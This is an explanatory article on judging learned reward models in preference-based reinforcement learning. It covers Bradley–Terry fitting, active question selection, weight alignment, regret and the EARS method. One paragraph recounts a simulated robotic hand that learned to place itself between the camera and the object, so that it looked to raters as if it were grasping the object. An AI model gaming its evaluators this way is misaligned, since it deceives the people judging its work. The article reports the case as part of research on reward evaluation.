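# Judging a learned reward model with and without training a policy on it

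## What is a learned reward model, and what can be tested about it?

A reward model is a function, learned from data, that scores a behaviour or a response. Engineers use one when they want a machine to do a task well but cannot write down what doing it well means. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. In a board game, the rules determine that reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives two harder examples, cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. It isn't clear how to write a formula for either task using a robot's sensor readings, and a rough formula will often produce behaviour that scores well but isn't what people wanted. People can usually still tell which of two attempts is better, so researchers collect these comparisons, fit a function to them, and use its scores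 as the reward.

A learned reward model may be wrong, and researchers test for this in two ways. Some compare the model with the reward it should have matched. Others train a policy on it and observe how the policy behaves. The question has gained some importance with language models. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) describes training on a learned reward as the central method for fine-tuning the strongest of these models.

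### A car, two trajectories and a choice

A policy is the rule or model that chooses actions. For a simulated car, it takes in the current state (where the car and its neighbours are and how fast they are moving) and outputs steering and acceleration. Running the policy for a few seconds produces a trajectory, the full sequence of states and actions. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) summarizes each driving trajectory with a few numbers, called features: distance to the closest lane, speed, heading angle, and distance to the other vehicles.

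A preference comparison shows a person two such trajectories and asks which one they prefer. Both begin in the same state, and the other car moves the same way in both. Bıyık and Sadigh ask for comparisons because people do not reliably put a number on a robot's action, struggle to demonstrate good behaviour on a robot with many joints, and tend to prefer behaviour that differs from what they demonstrate.

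The simplest reward function for this setting is linear. It multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

R(trajectory) = w₁ × feature₁ + w₂ × feature₂ + …

The features are known and the weights are not, so learning the reward means finding the weights. To get from a person's choices to weights, the learner needs an assumption about how choices depend on reward. Nearly all the work in this field assumes the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It makes the chance of preferring one behaviour to another a logistic function of their difference in reward:

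P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

Suppose a driver's true weights are 2 for lane-keeping and 1 for speed. Trajectory A scores 1 higher than trajectory B on lane-keeping and 0.5 lower on speed, so the feature difference is (1, −0.5) and the reward difference is 2 × 1 + 1 × (−0.5) = 1.5. The formula then gives a probability of about 0.82 that the driver picks A. If the rewards were equal, the probability would be 0.5. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other.

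The same formula lets the learner infer the weights from the driver's answers. Suppose the driver picks A, and the learner is comparing (2, 1) with (0.5, 2), which would describe a driver who cares mostly about speed. Under (0.5, 2), the reward difference is −0.5 and the chance of picking A is only about 0.38. The answer therefore raises the odds of (2, 1) over (0.5, 2) by a factor of roughly 2.2. Bıyık and Sadigh apply this update to a probability distribution over weight vectors, one answer at a time, until the distribution has narrowed.

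Choices do not fully determine a reward. Adding 100 to the reward of every trajectory leaves the differences between trajectories unchanged, so the predictions stay the same. Doubling the weights to (4, 2) keeps A ahead of B but raises the predicted probability that the person chooses A from 0.82 to 0.95. In this model, then, the size of the weights describes how consistently the person chooses, while their direction describes what the person wants. Bıyık and Sadigh cap the length of the weight vector at 1 because a vector and any positive multiple of it put every pair of trajectories in the same order.

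### From weights to neural networks

Nobody has a short list of hand-picked features that captures what makes a good summary of an essay, or good play in an Atari game seen as raw pixels. A neural network can replace the weighted sum without changing the data or the choice model. Christiano and colleagues had a network assign a reward to each moment of two video clips, added up the rewards for each clip, and put the two totals into the Bradley–Terry formula. They then adjusted the network to reduce the sum of the cross-entropy losses over the comparisons. The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the person's choice. If the totals differ by 1.5, the loss is about 0.20 when the person chose the clip with the higher total and about 1.70 when they chose the other.

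They also allowed for careless answers. Under the plain formula, a large enough reward gap makes it almost impossible for a person to pick the option with the lower reward, but real people make mistakes at some steady rate however obvious the choice. They therefore assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, which lowers the 0.82 above to about 0.79 and caps every prediction at 0.95.

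When the policy is a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text generated so far, an action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the trajectory is the finished response. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) asked people which of two summaries of a Reddit post was better, and released 64,832 of these comparisons. Their reward model was a language model that could already summarise, with a small extra layer that outputs a single number for a post and summary together. They trained it with the pairwise loss just described. The model scores the finished summary as a whole and gives no separate rewards for individual tokens.

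OpenAI's InstructGPT project applied the method to general instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how people ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs, so that each sitting produced more comparisons. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) still presents the same map from prompt and response to one score, with the same Bradley–Terry loss, and *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) still describes the InstructGPT sequence of pairwise comparisons, reward model and reinforcement learning.

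### The quantities that studies report

Some measures require the true reward, the one the learner is trying to recover. Researchers have it only in simulation, where they can write it themselves or take it from the game. They can then use it to evaluate the learned reward model and to generate the preference answers. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) gives both uses as reasons for working with Atari, where the game's score serves as the true reward. Text has no such score, so some language-model experiments use one reward model, called a gold reward model, in place of the true reward and test other reward models against it.

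Regret is the true reward lost by following the policy that is best for the learned reward instead of the one that is best for the true reward. If the best driving earns 10 points of true reward, and the driving that is best under the learned reward earns 9, the regret is 1. A learned reward can have the wrong weights and still have zero regret if the same driving is best under both rewards.

Measuring ranking accuracy requires only people's answers. Researchers hold out some comparisons when fitting the reward model, then calculate the share in which it scores the preferred item higher. Because people disagree with one another, this share should be compared with how often they agree. Stiennon and colleagues tested two reward models on summaries of news articles, which the models had not seen in training. The smaller model's accuracy was 62.4% and the larger model's was 66.5%, close to the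 66.9% rate at which two labelers agreed with each other.

Held-out log-likelihood is the average log probability that the reward model gave to the actual choices in the same withheld comparisons. Unlike accuracy, it depends on how confident the model is in each prediction. The weights (2, 1) and (4, 2) have identical ranking accuracy on any set of pairs, but the doubled weights lose more log-likelihood on every pair they rank incorrectly. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021), a robotics paper, reports log-likelihood alongside two measures based on the true weights. It notes that log-likelihood doesn't require knowing the true weights, but that the number has no direct interpretation and is therefore useful mainly for comparing methods.

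Optimisation means searching for behaviour that the reward model scores highly. The lightest kind is best-of-n, which draws n responses from an unchanged language model and keeps the one with the highest score. Heavier optimisation changes the policy itself, and KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from where it started. It is the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under the new policy and its probability under the old one, averaged over the new policy's own responses. It is zero if the policy hasn't changed.

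Stiennon and colleagues subtract a multiple of this log ratio from the reward during training. If the multiple is 0.1, a response that has become ten times as likely gets a penalty of about 0.23. They use the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single way of writing and to keep its responses similar to those the reward model was trained on.

### Two papers from 2017

Two papers from the summer of 2017 set the pattern for most of what followed. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) used a simulated car and a program that composed its own pairs of trajectories to learn as much as possible from each stated preference. They reported that its estimate converged on the desired reward faster than the estimates of methods that couldn't do this. They then ran a study with people. Bıyık and Sadigh, who took up the approach a year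 later, use a measure they credit to the 2017 paper called weight alignment, the cosine of the angle between the learned and true weight vectors. Measuring how close the learned weights come to the true ones is a test of parameter recovery, and a study can do it without training a policy.

Christiano and colleagues tested their reward model by training a policy on it and scoring the policy with the true reward, which neither the policy nor the reward model had seen. Contractors compared pairs of clips one to two seconds long, taking three to five seconds per pair on average. Meanwhile, the policy trained on the current version of the reward model and supplied new clips for the next comparisons. On eight simulated robotics tasks, with 700 human comparisons per task, the policies performed close to the level of ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. Results were more mixed on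 seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each. The policies learned substantially on most games and matched ordinary reinforcement learning on some, but failed to get past the first level of Qbert.

They also taught a one-legged simulated robot to do backflips with 900 answers, collected in under an hour. No true reward for backflips existed, so the only possible test was to watch the robot. The policy-training test judges a learned reward by the policy it produces. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) call this the rollout method in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*.

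Neither idea was new in 2017. Christiano and colleagues say that their algorithm follows the same basic approach as two papers from 2012 and 2014, which assumed a reward linear in hand-coded features. Gleave and colleagues trace the rollout method back to the earliest work on inferring rewards from demonstrations. A linear reward has only a handful of weights on named features, so each weight can be checked separately. This doesn't work for the millions of parameters in a neural network, because two networks with quite different parameters may compute the same scores. Anyone who learns a neural reward therefore has to test its outputs or its consequences.

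The two traditions overlap a little. The driving-style experiment in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) used participants' preference for the robot optimising a learned reward as evidence that the reward had come closer to what they wanted. Both traditions are also still in use. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) scores a learned reward by how well its ranking of trajectories agrees with the true reward's. It trains no policies, on the grounds that training any policy in its environments would take too many resources.

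### From answers to behaviour

Casper and colleagues divide the process into collecting feedback, fitting the reward model and optimising the policy. The policy's resulting behaviour adds a fourth part, and each test examines one of the four.

| Link | What happens there | What looks at it | Standard of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human answers | People choose between pairs | Agreement between labelers | Other people's answers |
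| Reward model | A function is fitted to the choices | Parameter recovery; ranking accuracy; held-out log-likelihood | True weights, or withheld answers |
| Optimiser | Training or best-of-n raises the learned reward | KL divergence | The starting policy |
| Behaviour | The policy acts | Policy-training test; regret | True reward, or human judges |

The two entries in the bottom row differ in whether the optimiser's failures can affect the result. Regret, as defined above, assumes an optimiser that finds the best policy for whatever reward it receives, so it attributes all loss to the reward model. A policy-training test uses a real optimiser, so a bad result may come from the optimiser or the reward model. In language-model work, people usually judge the trained policy. InstructGPT's labelers preferred the largest model's responses to those of GPT-3, the model it started from, 85% of the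 time. That figure reflects the combined effect of the labelers, the reward model and the training.

The reward model is often retrained on comparisons of the policy's new outputs. Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons of new clips from the policy throughout its training, so their scores reflect a reward model and a policy that developed together. The InstructGPT team could have done the same but took most of its comparisons from models not yet trained with reinforcement learning.

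The top row of the table doesn't apply to simulated answers, because when the true reward generates every choice, there are no mistakes from fatigue, confusion or a poor viewing angle. A good score further down the table therefore doesn't show what happens when people make such mistakes. Casper and colleagues recount an experiment in which people judged a simulated robotic hand from flat renderings of a three-dimensional scene. The hand was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to move between the viewer and the object, which looked the same on the screen. A reward model could predict those people's choices perfectly, and so get a perfect score for ranking accuracy, while rewarding a hand that never touched the object.

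## What do studies that stop at the learned reward measure, and why do they stop there?

Few people will answer thousands of questions about how a robot should move, so most studies that stop at the learned reward try to learn more from each answer. They use active preference learning, in which a program picks the pair of trajectories whose comparison should give the most information about the reward. Their main result is usually a curve showing how quickly the learned weights approach the true ones.

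### One round of questions

Each round begins with a belief, which is a probability distribution over possible weight vectors. The program chooses a pair of trajectories, the person picks the better one, and the program updates the belief with Bayes' rule.

Suppose a driver has one of three possible weight vectors for lane-keeping and speed. The driver cares only about lane-keeping under (1, 0), only about speed under (0, 1), and equally about both under (0.71, 0.71). The program starts by treating the three as equally likely. It shows the driver trajectories A and B, where A scores 2 higher on lane-keeping and 1 lower on speed, and the driver picks A.

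| Candidate weights | Probability before | Reward difference, A minus B | Chance of picking A | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.33 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| (0.71, 0.71) | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| (0, 1) | 0.33 | −1 | 0.27 | 0.15 |

The last column is each starting probability times the chance of the answer, rescaled so that the three add up to 1. The answer makes it unlikely, but not impossible, that the person cares only about speed. Real weights vary continuously, so a program can't list every candidate. Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, approximate the belief with 1,000 sampled weight vectors.

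The usual criterion for choosing the pair is mutual information, the amount the answer should reveal about the weights. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, write it as a difference between two uncertainties:

information gain = program's uncertainty about the answer − person's own uncertainty when answering

Both are entropies in bits, where a coin flip has 1 bit and a certain answer has 0. For the pair above, the program's average prediction is a 61% chance of A, which is 0.97 bits of uncertainty. If the driver's weights were known, 0.76 bits would remain on average over the three candidates, so the expected gain is 0.21 bits. If A were instead 1 better on both features, all three kinds of driver would probably choose it, and the gain would fall to about 0.005 bits. The best questions are ones the person can answer easily but whose answers the program can't predict.

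Volume removal, an older criterion that Bıyık and Sadigh used in 2018, leaves out the person's uncertainty. For each pair, it calculates how much probability each answer would remove from the belief before rescaling, and scores the pair by the smaller amount. It then chooses the pair with the highest score. The pair above scores 0.39. Two identical trajectories score 0.50, the maximum, because either answer halves the probability of every candidate. Rescaling then restores the original belief. Bıyık and colleagues proved in 2019 that a question with identical options is always an optimal choice under volume removal. They attribute the criterion's earlier success to the search for the best pair, which tended to get stuck on other, more informative pairs.

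Even when the options differ, volume removal can produce questions that nobody can answer well. If a household robot's speed could be anything from 0 to 10 metres per second, the person would have to choose between 4.9 and 5.1. *Asking Easy Questions* reports faster learning with information gain than with volume removal in simulation, and users found the information gain questions easier. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) attributes part of the faster learning to fewer wrong answers, especially early on.

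The same calculation gives a rule for when to stop asking questions. The program subtracts the effort of answering a question from its expected information gain and stops when even the best question has a negative result. If the driver's effort were equivalent to 0.25 bits, neither of the informative pairs above would be worth showing. This rule doesn't test whether the reward is good enough to use.

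### Comparing the belief with the true weights

Researchers compute weight alignment from a single learned vector, so they first average the weight vectors in the belief. Suppose the driver's true weights are (1, 0). Before the answer, the average points halfway between the two features, and its alignment is 0.71. After the answer, the average is about (0.74, 0.41), and its alignment is 0.88.

Now suppose the true weights are (0.71, 0.71). The average already points that way before the driver answers anything, so its alignment is a perfect 1.00. A driver with these weights would pick A two times in three, and when that happens the alignment drops to 0.96, even though the program has gained information.

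Mirenzi and Admoni (2027), in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, avoid this by first computing each candidate's alignment with the truth and then averaging those alignments, weighted by the belief. They call the result expected belief alignment. In the example, it starts at 0.80 and rises to 0.81 after the answer. The two measures differ because a spread-out belief has a short average vector, and the ordinary cosine ignores its length. In Mirenzi and Admoni's own example, a single answer makes the average perfectly aligned while the learner remains highly uncertain.

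The problem also occurs in a real study. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026), a paper on image generation, fitted preference weights for five simulated users and reports cosines between the fitted and true weights from about 0.87 to 0.99, or angles from about 30 degrees down to 8. One user's true weights were 0.22, 0.17, 0.19, 0.18 and 0.24, and the fitted weights had a cosine of 0.870 with them. Guessing five equal weights without any data would have scored 0.99, so even a cosine that looks high can be worse than an uninformed guess. A study that reports weight alignment should therefore also report what such a guess would have scored.

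Expected belief alignment also allows a general result about how many answers a learner needs. Mirenzi and Admoni show that the number of bits needed for high alignment grows at least in proportion to the number of features. A program that picks its own questions gains at most one bit per answer on average, because it can't tell in advance which answer it will get. In their simulations, with 10 to 30 features and error-free answers, such a program needed about 1.6 answers per feature to reach an expected alignment of 0.8. When a simulated teacher who knew the true weights chose the pairs, about 0.8 answers per feature were enough.

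### Five tasks and 100 true rewards

In 2024, Biyik and colleagues tried to shorten the time a person waits during active learning while the program searches for the next question. In four of their simulated tasks, the older one-at-a-time method took between 36 and 146 seconds per question. In the fifth, where a robot arm reaches for an object, it couldn't produce questions in a reasonable time. Choosing ten questions together cut the time to about 3 seconds per question.

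The difficulty with a batch is that the ten most informative questions may be nearly the same question. The program first shortlists 200 pairs from 500,000, but there are more than 10¹⁶ ways to choose ten of those, too many to check. The study compared six shortcuts. Over all the tasks, it ranked them as follows:

| Rank | Method | How it fills the batch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Determinantal point process | Adds questions that are both informative and unlike those already chosen |
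| 2 | Successive elimination | Finds the two most similar questions, drops the less informative one, and repeats |
| 3 | Simulated annealing | Runs a general-purpose search for the best batch, for as long as the slowest rival |
| 4 | Boundary medoids | Groups questions at the outer edge of the shortlist and takes one from each group |
| 5 | Medoids | Groups similar questions and takes one from each group |
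| 6 | Greedy | Takes the ten most informative, however similar |

The winning method scores a batch by the determinant of a matrix that combines how informative the questions are with how similar they are. For two equally informative questions with similarity s, the determinant is proportional to 1 − s², so a pair with similarity 0.1 scores about five times as high as a pair with similarity 0.9.

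The five tasks were the robot arm, the simulated car, a robot tossing an object at baskets, a lunar lander and a swimming robot. For each task, the researchers drew 100 random weight vectors to serve as true rewards and simulated a user for each one. Each simulated user answered 60 questions per method, or 90 for the lander, which has more features. The researchers ranked the methods by the area under the weight-alignment curve, which is larger when a method gets close to the true weights early. The determinantal method ranked first on every task except the lander, where successive elimination did.

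These simulated users never made a mistake, which removes one source of noise from the comparison but also much of the benefit of asking easy questions. Their preferences were also an exact weighted sum of the features the program had. A real driver may care about something not among those features, such as how jerky the ride is, and then no weight vector fully describes what the driver wants.

The trajectories in the question pool came from random actions, so few can have shown the task done well. Biyik and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter, because a learner can recover the true reward by comparing bad trajectories if their features vary enough. That is right for a linear reward with known features, where a weight learned from bad driving applies equally to good driving, but a reward learned by a neural network may not be accurate for behaviour unlike its training data.

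Biyik and colleagues don't score a policy because they study reward learning, not reward optimisation, and so consider the reward or regret of an optimised policy an unsuitable measure. They use weight alignment instead, acknowledge published criticism of it, and add held-out log-likelihood as a second measure.

They still looked at behaviour when they studied people. Ten volunteers each answered 150 questions about driving and 150 about tossing, which the researchers selected by successive elimination with the older volume-removal criterion. The researchers had no true weights for comparison, so they examined the learned weights, which suggested that most of the volunteers wanted similar driving. Two differed, one preferring to hit the other car rather than leave the road, and the second treating some collisions as near-misses that were acceptable for the sake of speed. The researchers also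 optimised driving for the rewards learned after different numbers of questions and published a video of it. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* similarly showed participants one trajectory optimised for each of the two rewards learned from their answers.

### A reward learned from imagined trajectories

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (September 2026) presents EARS (Experience-Free Autonomous Reward Specification), a method that learns the reward without running the environment at all. Two language models, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, first discuss the task and write a small set of features as code. For pandemic policy, these might include the share of people in critical condition and the severity of the lockdown. The models also guess a plausible range for each feature.

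EARS then makes up trajectories by drawing a total for each feature from its range. A trajectory is only this list of totals, and it may be one that no real epidemic could produce. The program picks the pairs on which the remaining candidate rewards disagree most. The two trajectories in a pair differ in at most two features, which makes the choice easier to think about. The answers determine the feature weights.

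The tests covered pandemic lockdown rules, insulin doses for a diabetes patient and a fleet of self-driving cars on a highway, with two true rewards for each. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, a rank correlation, measured agreement between the learned and true rankings. With 2,000 noisy answers generated from the true reward, EARS scored 0.73 and 0.94 on the two pandemic rewards and 0.74 and 0.71 on the two insulin rewards.

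In a second test, a language model answered the questions after reading a description of the goals that a careful person could have written. On the first insulin reward, EARS scored 0.85, while a language model that wrote the reward function directly from the same description scored 0.27. EARS did worse than the direct method on the first highway reward, and the two were almost equal on the second, at 0.95 and 0.94.

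EARS never samples the environment, but its evaluation used 500 trajectories sampled from policies saved at different stages of training on the true reward. The first experiment also used these trajectories to produce the answers EARS learned from. The true reward applies to real steps in the simulator and can't score an imagined list of totals, so the researchers fitted a substitute that could, choosing the one that best reproduced the true ranking of the 500 trajectories. The answers therefore contained information about the ranking used to test EARS, which probably raised its scores in that experiment. The experiment with language-model answers doesn't have this problem.

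### How good are the reasons for stopping?

The EARS paper stops at the learned reward mainly because training a policy on each one would take a lot of compute. An insulin episode lasts 5,760 steps, and the comparison with direct prompting involves up to 90 learned rewards, counting every method, true reward and repetition. That explains why the paper doesn't train a policy on every learned reward, but it doesn't really explain why it trains none at all. Someone had already trained policies in these environments to produce the test trajectories. One more training run per environment, on a reward learned by EARS, would have shown whether a score of 0.74 goes with sensible insulin doses.

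In short tasks such as the simulated car, the computation required is hardly a reason to stop at the learned reward, because a computer can search directly for the actions that score highest under it, without training a policy. Biyik and colleagues did this for their videos, and doing it for every final estimate in their main comparison would have taken about 3,000 searches. Some methods already run such searches while choosing questions. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) samples several weight vectors from the belief, finds a trajectory that does well under each, and builds its questions from those trajectories.

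A better argument for stopping at the learned reward is that a bad result in a policy-training test may come from the optimiser rather than the reward model. The EARS paper notes that finding the truly best policy in its environments is intractable, so it couldn't have computed regret exactly. Its rank correlation doesn't depend on how well policy training goes, and neither does weight alignment.

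This argument is weak when the best behaviour is easy to compute. Mirenzi and Admoni asked 101 people to teach a simulated robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup around a plate. The reward for each object peaks at a single position, which can be found for any set of weights with a little algebra, so they could report regret as well as expected belief alignment.

The results for alignment and regret didn't fully agree. Participants took turns with a simulated co-teacher whose lessons they couldn't see, and in some blocks the robot began each of the participants' rounds by showing them something it had learned. Its final alignment was higher when it chose what to show by estimating what the participant didn't know about its progress than when it simply summarised its belief. This difference was small but statistically significant. The difference in regret removed during participants'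 own rounds was even smaller and not significant. The alignment figure also reflects the co-teacher's rounds, so the two results aren't directly comparable. But they show that a study can reach a firmer conclusion from alignment than from the consequences of acting on the reward.

Learned weights can also be useful beyond the task in which a program learned them, and weight alignment can reveal faults that a policy trained on the original task would hide. For example, a delivery robot's owner might dislike long routes and dislike gravel even more, with true weights of −0.6 and −0.8. If the map used for the questions has no gravel, the routes don't differ in gravel, so no answer can change the robot's belief about that weight. The robot may then choose perfect routes on this map with a weight alignment of only 0.6, but it would choose badly on a map with gravel. Tung and colleagues note that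 rewards learned in a single fixed environment may not carry over to others, and their method changes the environment between questions, for instance by altering the terrain.

The EARS measure has less of this independence, because a rank correlation depends on which trajectories are ranked, and these came from training on the true reward in one environment. Training a policy on the learned reward would push it towards whatever that reward scores highly, which may include behaviour that none of the 500 trajectories contains. The paper argues that the measure is strong when the test set is large and diverse, and that it covers all the trajectories instead of only the top-ranked ones. But optimisation searches for the top-ranked ones, and a reward could put 499 of the 500 in the right order while giving its highest score to a disastrous lockdown policy.

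*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) checked the coefficient against agents trained in a racing game. The coefficient had to be computed from about 100 preferences before it predicted clearly better than chance which agents would be preferred after training. EARS has far more comparisons than that, from 500 trajectories ranked by the true reward, but it has no trained agents to check its scores against.

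Finally, a study may stop at the learned reward because its research question doesn't concern behaviour. This is a good reason in the 2024 comparison of batch methods, where all six methods used the same features, true rewards and model of the user, and differed only in how they chose questions for the user. A researcher who wants to know which method approaches the true weights in the fewest answers doesn't need to train a policy, but someone choosing a method for a real robot would also want to know whether the ranking holds for regret.

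The case for stopping at the learned reward is weaker for EARS. The paper says it focuses on aligned reward functions, not on ones that can train policies. But it opens with the problem of helping people specify rewards that lead to the outcomes they want, and only a policy can produce those outcomes.

The 2024 user study is another example of the research question's limits. Biyik and colleagues report that 70 questions were enough to reach safe and sensible driving. They judged this by looking at the optimised driving, and could not have determined it from a curve of weight alignment.

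## Do nearly correct weights give nearly correct behaviour?

Sometimes they do, but weight alignment can't show when, because it compares two weight vectors and leaves out the task and the planner, the program that turns weights into a path. *Do we use the Right Measure?* (Wilde and Alonso-Mora, 2023) demonstrates the problem with a robot that drives to a goal at constant speed and can choose how tightly to turn. Each path has two features, its length and its total squared jerk (jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes), and more of either lowers the reward.

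In an example from Wilde and Alonso-Mora, the user cares equally about a short path and a smooth one, so the true weights are (0.5, 0.5). Estimate A is (0.4, 0.6), which puts too much weight on smoothness, and estimate B is (0.6, 0.4), which puts too much on a short path. Both have an alignment of 0.98 with the true weights. Wilde and Alonso-Mora found the best path under each set of weights in two tasks with different goals, then scored each path with the true weights.

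| Weights | Alignment | True reward, task 1 | Regret, task 1 | True reward, task 2 | Regret, task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | −5.84 | 0 | −3.39 | 0 |
| A (0.4, 0.6) | 0.98 | −5.92 | 0.08 | −3.56 | 0.17 |
| B (0.6, 0.4) | 0.98 | −6.36 | 0.52 | −3.39 | 0 |

In task 1, B's regret is more than six times A's. In task 2, B has no regret and A is the worse estimate. (The paper's table gives B a relative reward of 0.1 in task 2, which must be a misprint for 1, because B's path earns the same as the best path.) Alignment can't distinguish the two estimates. Regret can, but a developer who measured it only in task 1 would keep A and get the worse path in task 2.

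### Why equal errors have unequal costs

Many different weights can lead a planner to the same path. Suppose a robot has to get past an obstacle, and the smoother route is longer. Over a range of weights, the planner returns the tightest possible detour on the smoother side. Increasing the weight on length changes nothing until it is high enough to make the planner switch to the shorter side. As the estimated weights move away from the true ones, regret can therefore stay flat for a while and then jump.

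In task 2, B probably falls in the same region as the true weights. In task 1 it clearly doesn't. The planner chose B's path under (0.6, 0.4), and the table shows that this path loses the user 0.52 under (0.5, 0.5). The path must therefore be at least 2.1 units shorter than the best one and have at least 3.1 units more jerk. A small change in the weights made the planner accept much more jerk in exchange for a much shorter path.

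The same thing happens in the driving simulator that many of these studies use. In *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020) drew 3,000 random weight vectors and compared each with a user's true weights. The errors in the weights were spread evenly, but the errors in the resulting paths clustered around a few values, even though the car's steering and acceleration could vary continuously.

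### How large can the loss be?

Wilde and Alonso-Mora prove two worst-case results. First, if alignment is even slightly below 1, the loss of true reward has no upper limit. Second, even if a training task's relative reward (the true reward earned as a share of the best possible) is only slightly below 1, there are test tasks where it cannot be guaranteed to exceed 0.

The loss can grow without limit while the alignment stays the same. Suppose the robot has only two paths, and path Y is 2.1 better than path X on one feature and 3 worse on the other. A user with weights (0.5, 0.5) loses 0.45 if the robot takes Y. B's weights score Y 0.06 higher than X, so the robot takes it. If both feature differences are 1,000 times larger, the robot still takes Y and the user loses 450, but B's alignment is still 0.98.

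This argument needs features that can differ by any amount. When they can't, high alignment does limit the damage. Write w for the true weights and w′ for the learned ones, φ* for the features of the trajectory that is best under w, and φ′ for the features of the one that is best under w′. Then

regret = w · (φ* − φ′)

The learned trajectory is the best one under w′, so w′ · (φ* − φ′) can't be greater than zero. Subtracting it from the right-hand side can only make that side larger or leave it unchanged:

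regret ≤ (w − w′) · (φ* − φ′) ≤ ‖w − w′‖ × ‖φ* − φ′‖

The last step holds because the dot product of two vectors is never more than the product of their lengths. Regret is therefore at most the distance between the weight vectors times the distance between the two trajectories' features. For weight vectors of length 1, the distance between them is √(2 − 2 × alignment), which is about 0.32 at an alignment of 0.95 and 0.14 at 0.99. If no two trajectories in a task are more than 10 apart in their features, regret is at most 3.2 at an alignment of 0.95.

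The bound also limits how much a switch between paths can hurt the user. At the weights where a planner switches, the two paths score equally, so the switch can do harm only to the extent that those weights differ from the true ones. A switch very near the true weights does little harm unless the paths' features differ enormously.

A real robot has a limited workspace and a limited time to act, so its features are bounded and the loss can't grow without limit. But a loss of 3.2 may be trivial in one task and more than the whole benefit of good behaviour in another. A study that reports alignment could also report how far apart the features of its trajectories can be, which would give readers an upper bound on the regret.

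Bounded features don't help in the same way with the result about test tasks, because a robot can do well in one task with badly wrong weights, as the delivery robot could on a map without gravel. High alignment does help, because it limits the loss in every task whose features stay within the same range. That limit is loose, while regret gives the exact loss in one task, so there is a reason to report both measures.

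### Correlations across random weights

Worst cases may be rare, so Wilde and Alonso-Mora also measured how alignment relates to reward in ordinary cases. They used three planning problems: a version of the path-planning task that adds closeness to people as a feature, the driving simulator, and a robot arm serving drinks. For each problem, they drew 100 random weight vectors with no negative weights. They took some of these as users' true weights and treated all 100 as possible estimates of each user's weights, without running any learning algorithm. Forty repetitions with different random seeds gave 1,000 combinations of user and task.

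| Problem | Features | Mean correlation, alignment and relative reward | Mean correlation, relative reward in training and test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path planning | 3 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Driving | 4 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Serving drinks | 8 | 0.45 | 0.80 |

These are Pearson correlations, which measure how close a relationship is to a straight line. Individual results varied widely around the averages. For driving, the correlation between alignment and reward ranged from −0.39 for one combination of user and task to 0.96 for another. For one path-planning user, estimates with an alignment of about 0.95 earned less than a quarter of the reward on a normalised scale.

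Some of the low averages don't reflect a harmful failure. In some driving tasks, most estimates with an alignment above 0.5 earned close to the best possible reward, so alignment predicts little, but an imperfect estimate also loses little reward. A curved relationship also lowers the Pearson correlation, even when better training results reliably go with better test results. In the driving problem, the rank correlation between training and test reward was 0.76, compared with a Pearson correlation of 0.48, so the estimates mostly kept the same order from training to test.

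Random weights are also a harsher test than the weights a real learning run ends with. With eight features, two random vectors of this kind typically have an alignment of about 0.75, and few pairs get near 0.95. The correlations therefore mostly reflect differences between bad and mediocre estimates, whereas a researcher choosing between two learning methods usually wants to compare good estimates with slightly better ones. The experiment gives good reason to distrust an alignment of 0.8, but much less evidence about 0.99, where the bound above starts to be useful.

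The earlier paper by Wilde, Kulić and Smith found far better transfer in the same driving simulator. They created 200 estimates of the weights for each of 40 simulated users and calculated each estimate's path error, the relative loss from following its best path. Path error in the training task correlated at 0.92 with path error in new tasks, while error in the weights correlated at only 0.28. In a version with more features, the figures were 0.80 and 0.27. They concluded that path error predicts behaviour in new situations better than error in the weights does.

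The later figure of 0.48 makes that conclusion look too general. The 2020 driving tests changed only the other car's starting state, so the new tasks closely resembled the old one. The 2020 users could also have negative weights, including a preference for not following the road. An estimate that gets such a preference backwards will probably do badly everywhere, which would raise the correlation. In a third problem from the 2020 paper, where a mobile robot crosses a building, neither kind of error predicted performance between new start and goal points.

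### Asking about behaviour instead of weights

If many weights produce the same path, there is little point in asking the user to tell them apart. Wilde and colleagues therefore choose questions by regret. Their program samples a set of weight vectors and finds the best path for each. For every pair of vectors, it calculates how much the user would lose if one were true and the robot followed the path for the other, then adds the loss in the opposite case. It multiplies this total by the current probability of each vector and shows the user the pair of paths with the highest score. Either answer is then evidence against a plausible and serious mistake.

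Suppose three weight vectors are still plausible, and two of them send the robot left around an obstacle while the third sends it right. A question designed to separate the two vectors that send it left scores zero, but a program that maximises information gain about the weights might still select it.

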